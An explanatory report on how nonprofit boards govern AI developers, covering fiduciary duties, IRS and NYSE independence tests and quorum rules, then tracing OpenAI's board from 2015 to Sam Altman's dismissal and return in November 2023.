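# Boards of nonprofit AI developers: composition, independence and the effect of director departures

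## What a nonprofit board does and what makes it independent

Some developers of advanced AI are nonprofits, and others are companies in which a nonprofit holds the controlling votes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best known. The board of directors of such an organisation is responsible for keeping it to a public mission. A nonprofit has no owners. The US tax authority's *Instructions for Form 990-EZ* class it with organisations "without owners or persons having beneficial interests". A company's shareholders can vote out directors they think are failing, but a nonprofit usually has nobody with that power. If its board is weak, nobody inside the organisation can correct management.

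### The board, its duties and its enforcer

A US nonprofit is normally a corporation under the law of one state, often Delaware. Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* places a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board. The section also applies to "nonstock" corporations, the usual form for a charity there, unless the founding charter provides otherwise. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets their pay, approves the largest decisions and leaves the rest to executives. Directors act by voting together, so a single director has no power to give orders.

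Some nonprofits, such as professional associations, have members who elect the board. Many charities have no members, and the sitting directors choose their new colleagues and successors. Lawyers call this a self-perpetuating board. An outsider can usually identify one from Form 990, the public annual return that larger US charities file. The IRS asks on line 7a whether anyone other than the board itself may elect or appoint directors, and a charity with a self-perpetuating board answers no. The arrangement protects a mission from takeover, since no investor or donor can buy the votes to replace the directors. It also means that directors tend to recruit people they already know and that a poor board can choose equally poor successors. Bylaws often let a majority of directors remove a colleague, including one who disagrees with them.

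Directors owe fiduciary duties to the organisation and, in a charity, to its mission. A management scholar writing for Digital Planet, a research site at Tufts University, lists these duties as care, loyalty and obedience. Care means making decisions diligently, so directors should read the papers, attend meetings and ask questions. However, the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the corporation's officers, so a board that hears only what the chief executive chooses to tell it can know very little and still satisfy the law.

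Loyalty means putting the organisation's interests ahead of one's own and dealing openly with conflicts of interest. According to Digital Planet, a director who draws a salary from the organisation has a conflict by nonprofit standards, so every insider director is conflicted to some degree.

Lawyers disagree about whether directors have a separate duty of obedience, which would require them to act in line with the organisation's mission. Some recognise only the duties of care and loyalty, and treat fidelity to the mission as part of loyalty to a charity. The disagreement matters more when honest directors want to reinterpret or change the mission than when a director steals money, which breaches loyalty on either view. A strict duty of obedience ties directors to the purposes in the charter, while a duty of loyalty leaves them more room to argue that other purposes would now serve the charity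 better.

If a company's directors breach these duties, its shareholders can sue. A charity's beneficiaries are the public, and courts seldom allow a member of the public to bring such a case. State law instead gives the job of enforcing the duties to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who represents the public's interest in charitable assets. An attorney general can demand records, negotiate conditions on a transaction, and ask a court to remove directors or recover money. The attorneys general of the state where the charity incorporated and the state where it keeps its assets may both have a claim to act. California also allows a sitting director to sue.

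This outside enforcement usually comes late. An attorney general can block a bad transaction but can't supervise a chief executive from week to week. Charity offices are small relative to the number of charities they oversee, and they depend heavily on filings, complaints and press reports. GRF (2019), an accountancy firm, lists attorneys general among those who look at how many independent directors a nonprofit reports. Officials can get that number easily, but they can't learn from it what the directors do in the boardroom.

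### How a nonprofit controls a company

A nonprofit may own a business. Digital Planet cites the Lenfest Institute, which owns the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, and BRAC, a development organisation founded in Bangladesh that controls several for-profit enterprises. In the simplest case the nonprofit holds most of the voting shares, elects the subsidiary's directors and can remove them.

A charity can also keep control of a company while owning a small part of its value. Under the Delaware Code, a certificate of incorporation may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A charity with 10% of the company's value could therefore elect most of the company's directors, while investors with the other 90% elected a minority or none. The charity's board would then govern the company indirectly, by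 choosing the directors who choose its chief executive.

US tax rules give a charity a reason to want such control. The IRS asks charities in joint ventures with taxable partners whether they have a written policy to protect their tax-exempt status. Its examples of safeguards include having enough control over the venture to ensure that it furthers the charitable purpose, and setting terms that put that purpose ahead of maximising the partners' profits.

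The same people often sit on the boards of a nonprofit and its subsidiary, and their duties to the two organisations may conflict. The IRS counts only financial conflicts for the conflict-of-interest question on Form 990. It gives the example of a person on the boards of two charities, one of which has publicly opposed a bill that the other may endorse. She may have a conflict, but not for the purposes of the form, because she gains no money either way. A director who must choose between a charity's mission and its subsidiary's growth is in much the same position if she has no financial stake in the outcome.

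The subsidiary may be a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware's statute requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. Digital Planet describes the duty more weakly, saying that the board "may" consider people other than the owners. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance. PBC status therefore allows directors to put the mission ahead of profit in a given decision but puts little outside pressure on them to do so. A nonprofit can supply that pressure if it has the votes to replace them.

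An investor without the right to elect a director may negotiate for a board observer instead. An observer attends meetings and usually receives the papers, but has no vote, does not count towards a quorum, and generally owes none of a director's fiduciary duties. The IRS has charities count only people who can vote on all board matters when they report the board's size on Form 990, which excludes observers. Observers can still influence a discussion, and they learn early what the board is planning.

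### Two tests of independence

In ordinary speech, an independent director is an outsider with no reason to favour management. Formal rules test for independence in different ways. The IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* guidance bars charities from using their own definition on Form 990 and warns that other rules may define the word differently. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has a separate test for the companies it lists, most of which must have a majority of independent directors.

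| | IRS, Form 990 | NYSE |
|---|---|---|
| Period | The current tax year | For most ties, the past three years |
| Employment | No pay as an officer or employee of the nonprofit or a related organisation | No employment by the company; no close relative as an executive officer |
| Other pay | No more than $10,000 as a contractor, apart from reasonable director's fees | No more than $120,000 in any twelve months, apart from director's fees |
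| Business dealings | None that the nonprofit must report on Schedule L, by the director or family | Payments between the company and the director's employer no higher than $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater |
| General judgement | None | The board must find that the director has no material relationship with the company |
| What does not disqualify | Donations of any size | Even a large shareholding, by itself |

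Charities use Schedule L of the return to report dealings with insiders, which include loans and grants to directors, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. In one IRS example, a director is not independent because she is a partner with more than 35% of a law firm that charges the charity $120,000. If she were an employed associate at the firm, and not an owner or officer, the charge would not affect her independence.

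The IRS and NYSE tests can give opposite results. Suppose Ana Reyes led research at an AI nonprofit until June 2024 and then joined its board without pay. On the nonprofit's IRS return for 2026, she counts as independent because she earned nothing from it that year. Under the NYSE standard, she would not qualify until June 2027 because she was an employee within the previous three years. Now suppose the nonprofit pays her $40,000 for consulting in 2028. That exceeds the IRS limit of $10,000, so she no longer counts as independent on the return. But it is below the NYSE limit of $120,000, and she left her job more than three years earlier, so she would meet the NYSE standard if the board also judged the relationship immaterial.

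Each test addresses a different problem. The IRS conditions mostly concern people who take money out of a charity. The NYSE states that its concern is independence from management, so it does not object to large shareholdings, since a director who owns many shares has good reason to watch the executives on behalf of other shareholders. But when a nonprofit controls a valuable company, a director with a personal stake in that company gains when it puts profit before the mission. Yet the IRS's four conditions cover pay and transactions and do not mention merely holding such shares. OpenAI has agreed on a further test with California's attorney general.

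The NYSE also exempts a company from its rule requiring a majority of independent directors if one holder has more than half the votes for directors. A company under a nonprofit's voting control could therefore list its shares without meeting this requirement, and independent oversight would then depend on the nonprofit's own board.

Both tests deal mainly with financial independence, which does not ensure independence from the chief executive. A director may take no money from the organisation and still owe her seat to the chief executive, invest alongside him or hope for his help elsewhere. The IRS asks about some of these ties on a separate line of the form, for example when two people each run a public company and sit on each other's boards. The charity must disclose that relationship but can still count an outside director as independent. Delaware applies a stricter standard when a court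 reviews a particular transaction. A "disinterested" director must have no relationship, professional or otherwise, that would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity about the transaction, though being nominated by someone with an interest in it does not by itself disqualify her.

Independence of thought is even harder to certify. It means the willingness to reach an unwelcome conclusion and vote on it, which depends on temperament, on knowing enough to doubt management's reports, and on having a reputation that does not rest on the organisation's success. A former employee who fails the NYSE's independence test may have more of it than a board of financially independent friends who share every assumption.

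### Quorum, votes and vacancies

A board can act only if a quorum, the minimum number of directors required, is present. Under the Delaware Code's default rule, a quorum is a majority of the total number of directors, and a majority of those present decides. Bylaws can lower the quorum to one third, and a nonstock corporation's charter can set it even lower.

A hypothetical Delaware nonprofit follows the default rules and has seven directors, five of them outsiders and two executives. Its quorum is four. A motion needs four votes if all seven directors attend but only three if four attend, so three directors can commit the organisation.

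If three of the five outsiders resign, the remaining four directors can still do business, but only if all four attend, so any one of them can halt it by staying away. The outsiders, who had a five-to-two majority over the executives, are now tied with them two to two. A tied motion fails, so the executives can block any new appointment they dislike. If one more outsider resigns, the three remaining directors can't approve a budget or dismiss the chief executive, even unanimously. They can still fill the empty seats, but the two executives could outvote the last outsider on whom to appoint.

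The quorum stays at four throughout because it depends on the total number of seats, including vacant ones. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (2020), Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, applied that rule to a struggling defence company. Resignations had left George Farley as the only director on a three-seat board. He said he had asked several people to join and all had declined. Farley then issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Laster held both acts invalid because a three-seat board needs two directors for a quorum, and a sole remaining director cannot avoid that requirement by signing a written consent. Laster left open whether the court might validate the acts later.

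By then, holders of 58% of the company's stock had already removed Farley, in 2018, and installed three new directors. They could also have asked the court to order an election. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, explains that anyone with at least 10% of the voting stock can do this when the directors in office are less than a majority of the whole board. A charity with no members has no such voters, so its remaining directors choose the next board unless its charter or bylaws provide another way or an attorney general intervenes.

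A board that is losing directors can remain able to act by cutting its number of seats while it still has a quorum, as Applied Energetics' directors apparently did in 2012, going from six seats to three. The drawback is that a smaller number of people can then make the biggest decisions.

The timing of a resignation also affects who chooses the replacement. In Delaware, a resignation takes effect on delivery unless the director names a later date or event. According to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a director who names a later date can by default still vote on her replacement, which she could not do if she resigned immediately.

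### The parts of governance capacity

Governance capacity is a board's practical ability to oversee management. It has seven parts: number of directors, independence, expertise, time, information, staff and leverage. Published codes of good practice and the NYSE's rules for listed companies cover several of these parts, but the NYSE's rules do not bind an unlisted nonprofit.

A board needs enough directors to keep working after one resigns and to fill its committees without relying on the same two people for everything. The NYSE requires at least three directors on an audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts. A board can be independent in one of the three senses already described but not the others.

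Directors' expertise has to match the organisation they oversee. Every member of a listed company's audit committee must be able to read financial statements or learn to do so soon after joining, and at least one must have accounting or financial management experience. An AI developer's board also needs people who can judge technical claims about its models, and people with enough experience running large projects or organisations to recognise an implausible budget or delivery date.

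Directors can easily promise more time than they give, especially when they are unpaid. The NYSE tells prospective audit committee members to weigh their existing commitments before accepting. In an IRS example, a charity emails the final version of its return to every director before filing, but no director reviews it. The charity may still report on the form that it gave the board a complete copy.

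The value of the other parts of independence depends on what directors know. Directors who rely on the chief executive for facts will struggle to catch the chief executive's errors, so they need other sources, such as auditors, outside experts and employees who can report concerns without fear of retaliation. Part-time directors also need staff to help them use these sources. The compensation committee of a listed company may hire its own lawyers and consultants, and the company must pay for them. Nonprofit directors who have no such budget must rely on management's lawyers when they investigate management.

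A board's leverage is its ability to make its decisions hold. A board may validly vote to dismiss a chief executive, for good reasons, and still have to reverse the decision if employees threaten to leave or investors withhold money the organisation can't do without. To make a dismissal last, directors usually need, besides legal authority, a successor who is ready to start and reasons they can explain to the people whose cooperation they depend on.

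## OpenAI's board from 2015 to mid-2023: how nine directors became six

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with two directors, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. By the end of 2022 its board had nine members. Three then left within four months, and nobody replaced them. In November 2023 four of the remaining six dismissed Altman as chief executive.

Throughout this period the directors chose one another. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity registry, includes the nonprofit's bylaws of January 2016. Under these bylaws the directors are the nonprofit's only members, and the members elect and remove directors and set the number of seats. A director who leaves the board immediately stops being a member. OpenAI is therefore an exception to the rule of thumb about line 7a of Form 990. On its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023,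 the nonprofit answered yes to the question of whether members elect the board, but explained that the members are the directors, so the board was still self-perpetuating.

The bylaws called for an election every year, but a director stayed in office until the members elected a successor, so a board that could not agree on new directors could keep its existing ones.

### Who sat on the board

The day after Altman's dismissal, Loeber reconstructed the board's membership in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* from archived web pages, tax filings and directors' LinkedIn profiles. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* compiles data from the nonprofit's tax returns, including names and pay for each year from 2016. The 2023 departure dates are those OpenAI reported to the IRS.

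| Director | On the board | Background | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | From December 2015 | Co-founder; president, later chief executive | Insider |
| Elon Musk | December 2015 to February 2018 | Co-founder; chief executive of Tesla | Tesla |
| Chris Clark | 2016 to late 2017 or early 2018 | OpenAI's first chief operating officer | Insider |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2017 to autumn 2021 | Executive director of Open Philanthropy | Major donor; family link to the founders of Anthropic |
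| Greg Brockman | From 2017 | Co-founder; chief technology officer, later president | Insider |
| Ilya Sutskever | From February 2018 or earlier | Co-founder; research director, later chief scientist | Insider |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 to 6 February 2023 | Founder of LinkedIn; partner at the venture capital firm Greylock | AI investments; co-founded another AI company in 2022 |
| Adam D'Angelo | From April 2018 | Chief executive of Quora; former chief technology officer of Facebook | Quora's chatbot platform, Poe |
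| Sue Yoon | September 2018 to November 2019 | Entrepreneur in residence at First Round; later robotics at Google | None reported |
| Tasha McCauley | From 2018 | Technology entrepreneur | Advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Shivon Zilis | From 2019 or 2020 to 25 February 2023 | Executive at Neuralink; earlier an adviser to OpenAI | Works for a Musk company and has children with him |
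| Will Hurd | May 2021 to 31 May 2023 | Former Republican congressman and CIA officer | Presidential campaign, 2023 |
| Helen Toner | From September 2021 | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Formerly at Open Philanthropy; same advisory board as McCauley |

The records conflict on when some directors served. Hoffman's LinkedIn profile lists him as joining in March 2018, but his name first appears on the tax return for 2019. In March 2019 OpenAI named Zilis as a director in a blog post, while its new homepage, published the same day, still listed Yoon. The tax returns list Yoon for 2019 and Zilis only from 2020.

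OpenAI reported eight voting directors for 2020, four of them independent. Five of the eight were outsiders, so one outsider failed the IRS test for independence. OpenAI did not say which, but Zilis is the most likely, because the nonprofit paid her $200,000 that year and paid the other outsiders nothing. Her pay later fell and came from a related organisation. She and Hurd each received $75,000 in 2022, when Hoffman, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were unpaid. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 shows nine voting directors, six of them independent. The six must include Zilis and Hurd, which IRS rules allow if their pay was a reasonable director's fee. OpenAI estimated that each outside director gave the nonprofit three hours a week.

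### Founders, a donor, investors and policy specialists

OpenAI drew its early directors from its founders and staff. Musk and Altman started as co-chairs, and Clark, Brockman and Sutskever joined them by early 2018.

Karnofsky's seat came with a grant from Open Philanthropy, the organisation he ran, which funds work on risks from advanced AI among other causes. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why its staff recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy then proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director. Its staff expected most of the benefit to come from this role rather than from the research the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue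 for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, its grant made up about a quarter of the $117 million in contributions that the nonprofit reported for 2017 to 2019. That share would be large enough to give a donor influence with or without a seat. People have disputed whether the grant bought the seat. An unnamed commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* described Altman's attitude as a relaxed invitation to join in, not an offer to sell a seat to close a deal. The commenter also considered it normal for a young organisation to give major funders a board seat. A comment in the same thread credits Karnofsky with making room for safety and governance concerns and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them,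 but concedes that one director's influence is hard to establish.

The 2016 bylaws gave no donor a right to appoint directors. Karnofsky needed the other directors' votes to join the board and to stay on it, regardless of any agreement between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI.

Most of the next directors came from technology companies and venture capital. After Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI said it planned to add another director, and D'Angelo joined two months later. According to Newsday (2023), D'Angelo wrote at the time that work towards general AI, "with safety in mind", was important and underappreciated. Loeber found no announcement that Hoffman, Yoon or McCauley had joined. In 2021 the board added public policy expertise by appointing Hurd, who knew Congress and the intelligence services, and Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown.

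By the end of 2022, the six outside directors had between them founded, run and invested in companies, served in government and studied AI policy. The three insiders supplied most of the board's technical knowledge of OpenAI's models.

### The 2019 rule on financial stakes

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership to raise more money than donors would give. The partnership could pay investors and employees a limited return, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. Under the rules OpenAI announced, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

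OpenAI told California's charity regulator in its filing for 2020 that its officers and a minority of its directors held direct or indirect interests in the partnership. This is consistent with the first limit but is not evidence of how the second worked.

The rule covered shareholdings, which the IRS test does not, but it applied only to stakes in OpenAI's own partnership. A director could still own or invest in a competitor of OpenAI, or be married to a competitor's founder. As the board shrank from nine directors to six, the number who could hold stakes in the partnership fell from four to two.

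For conflicts outside the rule, OpenAI relied on a general conflict-of-interest policy and annual disclosures. In its return for 2023, the nonprofit said it monitored and enforced the policy by having the secretary remind directors and officers of it once a year and answer their questions. This arrangement was poorly suited to telling a powerful director to leave, since the secretary, Clark, was an executive who earned $50,000 from the nonprofit that year and $325,000 from a related organisation.

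### Musk and Karnofsky leave

OpenAI announced in February 2018 that Musk was leaving to avoid a potential conflict of interest, which Newsday identifies as one with Tesla. Newsday calls this the ostensible reason and describes a falling-out between Musk and Altman. Loeber cites press reports that Musk had proposed taking over OpenAI, which its other leaders refused. Both explanations could be true, because a real conflict with Tesla could have been a convenient reason to give for leaving after a quarrel. The return for 2018 records that Musk resigned, but Loeber writes that OpenAI removed him.

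When Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships from the start. The siblings later helped found Anthropic, a competing AI developer, which gave Karnofsky a further conflict of interest. He resigned in autumn 2021 and gave this as his reason. OpenAI did not announce his departure at the time, but removed his name from its website between October and November.

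Loeber suspects that Karnofsky picked Toner to take over what looked like a permanent Open Philanthropy seat. She had worked there, and her name appeared on the website when his disappeared. A reader replied beneath Loeber's timeline that the agreement covered only three years and had already expired, so Karnofsky could recommend Toner but not appoint her. The reply fits the bylaws better and is consistent with the grant's three-year term. But a departing colleague's recommendation can have a lot of influence on a board that chooses its own new members.

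### Three departures in 2023

The public learned of the 2023 departures after they happened. Loeber, using press reports, dated Zilis's resignation to 23 March and Hurd's to 13 July. OpenAI's tax return for that year, which Altman signed in November 2024, gives 25 February and 31 May. Hoffman had left on 6 February. The board therefore had six members for the five and a half months before it dismissed Altman.

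Hoffman, who had co-founded an AI company the year before, said he was leaving to avoid potential conflicts with his investments. But a reader commenting on Loeber's timeline, citing the news site Semafor, wrote that Altman had forced him out. This account is second-hand, and Altman could not formally have removed a director alone, since removal took a majority of the members. A chief executive can still press a director to resign by insisting that a conflict has become untenable. Hoffman may have had a real conflict and been unwilling to leave over it.

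Zilis gave no public reason for leaving. Commentators guessed that she left because she had children with Musk. The same reader, again citing Semafor, replied that news of the children was old by then, and that she stepped down only after Musk had ended Twitter's contract with OpenAI and begun to criticise OpenAI heavily. If so, her link to Musk mattered because he had become an opponent of OpenAI.

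Hurd left to concentrate on his campaign for the Republican presidential nomination, which he abandoned in October. US law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns, but their directors may run for office in a private capacity, so the law did not require him to resign. Still, a candidate on the board would have made it harder for OpenAI to show that it was staying out of the race, and nothing suggests that he had a hidden motive for leaving.

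Hoffman had long experience of founding and financing technology companies. Zilis had been an executive at another research-heavy company and had advised OpenAI before joining its board. Hurd was the only director who had served in Congress or the CIA. Their departures left the board with less business experience, though D'Angelo had experience of running a technology company and McCauley was an entrepreneur. No remaining director had Hurd's background in government. The board also had half as many outsiders to share the work, each giving about three hours a week.

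The board had not filled the three vacant seats by November. Loeber asked whether a deadlock was to blame, and a reader replied that it was, citing reports in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* of a stalemate over nominations. With six directors present, a candidate needed four votes, so any three directors could block an appointment. If the board was divided three against three, whichever side chose the seventh director would gain a majority, so each side had reason to prefer an empty seat to the other's candidate. The board had equal numbers of insiders and outsiders, though the directors may not have divided along those lines.

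### The outsiders who stayed

The outsiders left on the board were D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Loeber argues that all three had conflicts of their own.

D'Angelo's company, Quora, had built Poe, an AI chatbot platform that relied partly on OpenAI's models but also partly competed with its products. Loeber thinks D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe, since Hoffman had left over a less direct conflict. The comparison is fair, because Musk and Karnofsky had also cited competing interests when they left, and OpenAI had no published standard that explained why D'Angelo could stay.

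How much D'Angelo's conflict of interest mattered depends on the decision. A vote on the prices or features that OpenAI offered to other developers would have directly affected Quora's business. The effect of a vote on who should be chief executive was much harder to predict, because Quora was a customer as well as a competitor and stood to lose if OpenAI's service deteriorated. OpenAI counted D'Angelo as independent at the end of 2023 and reported no business transactions between the nonprofit and its directors that required disclosure. These answers do not settle the matter, because the form's question about transactions concerns dealings with the nonprofit itself, and the for-profit side ran the business.

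Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, an international research organisation founded in Britain. Loeber calls the centre highly ideological and argues that two directors who shared such a strong association would vote together predictably. He adds that Open Philanthropy had provided most of the centre's funding and had links to Anthropic, in which he saw "a hint of corporate conflict". One reader objected that "highly ideological" was a contested judgement. Another wrote that Open Philanthropy appeared to have had no part in the events of November.

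The link to Anthropic is weak because it runs from the centre through its funder to Karnofsky's family, and Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board two years earlier. The argument about voting together is stronger. Two directors with similar training and colleagues are likely to interpret evidence the same way, and they hold a third of the votes on a board of six. But a charity may reasonably want directors who care about its mission, and governing AI safely is close to OpenAI's stated purpose. Altman and Brockman, who ran the company together, were at least as likely to vote together.

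Loeber says that three of the six directors, all outsiders, had conflicts. He does not count the insiders. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all paid by a related organisation and worked for the business they oversaw as directors. If Loeber's objections to the outsiders are sound, all six directors had ties. He does not accuse any of them of acting on a conflict.

### The votes needed to dismiss a chief executive

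Four directors, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Whether four votes would have been enough earlier in the year depends on how many directors the board had then.

| In 2023 | Directors | Outsiders and insiders | Majority of the whole board | Enough with four votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6 February | 9 | 6 and 3 | 5 | No |
| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 and 3 | 5 | No |
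| After Zilis left | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 | Yes |
| After Hurd left | 6 | 3 and 3 | 4 | Yes |

On the full board of nine, the four directors who dismissed Altman would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. By the time Zilis left, four votes were a majority, and they still were after Hurd left. Loeber suggests that the dismissal would have been less likely if "even just one" of the three had remained. The four would still have had a majority on that board of seven, so the extra director could have argued against the dismissal or warned Altman, but could not have blocked it with a vote.

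The departures also weakened the outsiders as a group. With six of the nine votes, they could have dismissed a chief executive without any insider's support and with one vote to spare. Once they held only three of six, they needed at least one insider to pass anything, and in the November dismissal that insider was Sutskever.

Under the 2016 bylaws, a motion could pass without a majority of the whole board. A quorum was a majority of the directors then in office, and a majority of those present could decide. On a board of nine, at least five had to attend. The four could have won a vote with five, six or seven directors present, but with eight present the vote could have tied four to four. Every director was entitled to notice of a special meeting, normally at least 48 hours if it came by phone or email, so the other five could have defeated the motion by all attending or prevented the meeting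 by all staying away.

Once the board had six members, its quorum was four, so the other four directors could meet without Altman or Brockman. Delaware's default rule counts vacant seats, so if the board had still had nine authorised seats, the quorum would have been five and those four could not have held a valid meeting.

The bylaws also let the directors, acting as members, remove a colleague without a meeting or prior notice. They could do this at any time, with or without cause, by signing a written consent. They needed as many signatures as they would have needed votes with every member present, which was five on a board of nine and four on a board of six. The board itself could act in writing only if every director agreed, so four of six could not dismiss the chief executive that way while he was still a director. But the four could first have removed Altman and Brockman from the board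 as members, and then dismissed Altman unanimously as the remaining directors.

These rules may have changed by 2023. The 2016 bylaws capped the board at seven directors, but OpenAI reported eight for 2020, so it had presumably amended the bylaws by then. The amendment may have changed only the number of seats, or the quorum and consent provisions as well. On its 2023 return, OpenAI still described the directors as the members who elected the board.

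If all three absent directors had stayed, and each had independently had a 0.3 probability of backing the dismissal, the chance that at least one would have supplied the fifth vote is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). If each probability were only 0.1, the chance falls to about 27%. With only two of them still on the board, the figures are 51% and 19%. Nobody has evidence for these probabilities, so they only illustrate how much the answer depends on what one believes about three people. The departures could have been decisive, or the dismissal could have passed anyway.

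The calculation assumes that the three would have decided independently, which is doubtful because they would have heard the same complaints from the same colleagues and weighed them together. A hesitant director often waits to see what a respected one does, so Hoffman's view might have swayed the other two. If the three had always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a fifth vote would have been no higher than the chance for one person, 30% or 10%. The calculation also assumes the original four votes, although Sutskever or D'Angelo might have judged the case differently after hearing Hoffman or Hurd argue against removing Altman. And to find a fifth vote, the four would have had to approach people who might have told Altman immediately.

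## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors had lost their seats. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but lacked most of the other things a board needs to make such a decision last.

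### The directors' evidence

Much of the evidence came from senior people inside the company. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a *New Yorker* investigation (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), reports that Sutskever, the chief scientist, sent secret memos to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner in the autumn of 2023. The four had been discussing for weeks whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run OpenAI. A Vietnamese summary of the investigation, Znews' *Sự thật về cha đẻ ChatGPT*, adds that Sutskever compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents. He photographed them with a phone to avoid detection on company devices and set the memos to delete themselves. One memo opened with a list accusing Altman of lying.

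Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had also told the board about problems with Altman's management, according to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, which draws on more than 300 interviews. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) relays the book's account in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*. Zeff (2024) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* that in October two executives brought the directors allegations about Altman's conduct. Toner has said they supplied screenshots and documents.

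Toner gave her fullest public account in May 2024, on a podcast called the TED AI Show. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* counts five supporting examples. The best known is that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which Hetzner (2024) put in the headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Toner also said that Altman did not tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The 2019 rule on financial stakes covered only OpenAI's own partnership, so the board depended on Altman to disclose such an interest.

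According to the technology news site The Decoder, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, answered the complaint about ChatGPT by pointing out that OpenAI had released the underlying model eight months earlier and launched ChatGPT as a research project, and that nobody could have foreseen its commercial success. This is a good defence of the launch, but in making it they concede that the directors heard about it late. Toner later gave a fairly innocent explanation in an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, where she said the episode showed how fast these companies make decisions under competitive pressure. Directors who gave OpenAI three hours a week would miss a lot at that speed even if nobody meant to deceive them.

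Toner's complaint about safety is more serious. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. She discussed those processes again in 2026 as a witness in Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. According to The Verge's trial coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, she described the methods of OpenAI's safety board, which is separate from the board of directors, as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If so, the directors would have learned little about how safe the models were even from an accurate report on those methods.

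Both sides agree that no particular safety dispute caused the dismissal. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI* reports that Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* the reason was a lack of trust. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she also rejected reports that a secret research project called Q* had prompted the dismissal. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI, also attributed the dismissal to a lack of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors.

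The directors therefore had a good deal of evidence from people with direct knowledge, but Altman had not answered it, no outside investigator had tested it, and the executives who supplied it still worked for him.

### The dispute over Toner's seat

By Toner's account, Altman also tried to push her off the board that autumn after objecting to a paper she had published. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom Willison (2023) quotes, argued that the paper was a pretext. In Gwern's view, removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing directors who agreed with him.

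Whether Altman could have gained control of the board by removing Toner depended on Sutskever. Under the 2016 bylaws, removing her required four of the six directors' votes. Altman and Brockman had two, so they needed two more from Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley. They would then have held two of the five remaining seats, and Sutskever's support would have given them the majority needed to choose every later director. Altman could also have persuaded Toner to resign, which required no vote.

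Gwern inferred Altman's motive from the arithmetic, but Altman may simply have thought that a director should not publish criticism of her own company. Still, the other directors could do the same arithmetic, and if they believed Altman was trying to change the board's membership, they had a reason to act before he succeeded, which helps explain why they moved so quickly.

### The vote and the public statement

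Altman was in Las Vegas for the Formula 1 race when Sutskever told him on a video call that the board had dismissed him. According to 凤凰网, Altman asked how he could help. He had at most ten minutes' warning before the dismissal took effect. Sutskever told Brockman on a separate call soon afterwards. Brockman had lost his board seat but not his job, and he resigned the same day.

According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman. But it also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without giving important stakeholders advance notice, making a full inquiry, or giving Altman an opportunity to respond to their concerns.

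Toner has said the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them once he suspected it. If they were right, a hearing would have ended the attempt to remove him. But it would have let the directors test the allegations against his replies. The directors also kept the plan from staff, investors and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer.

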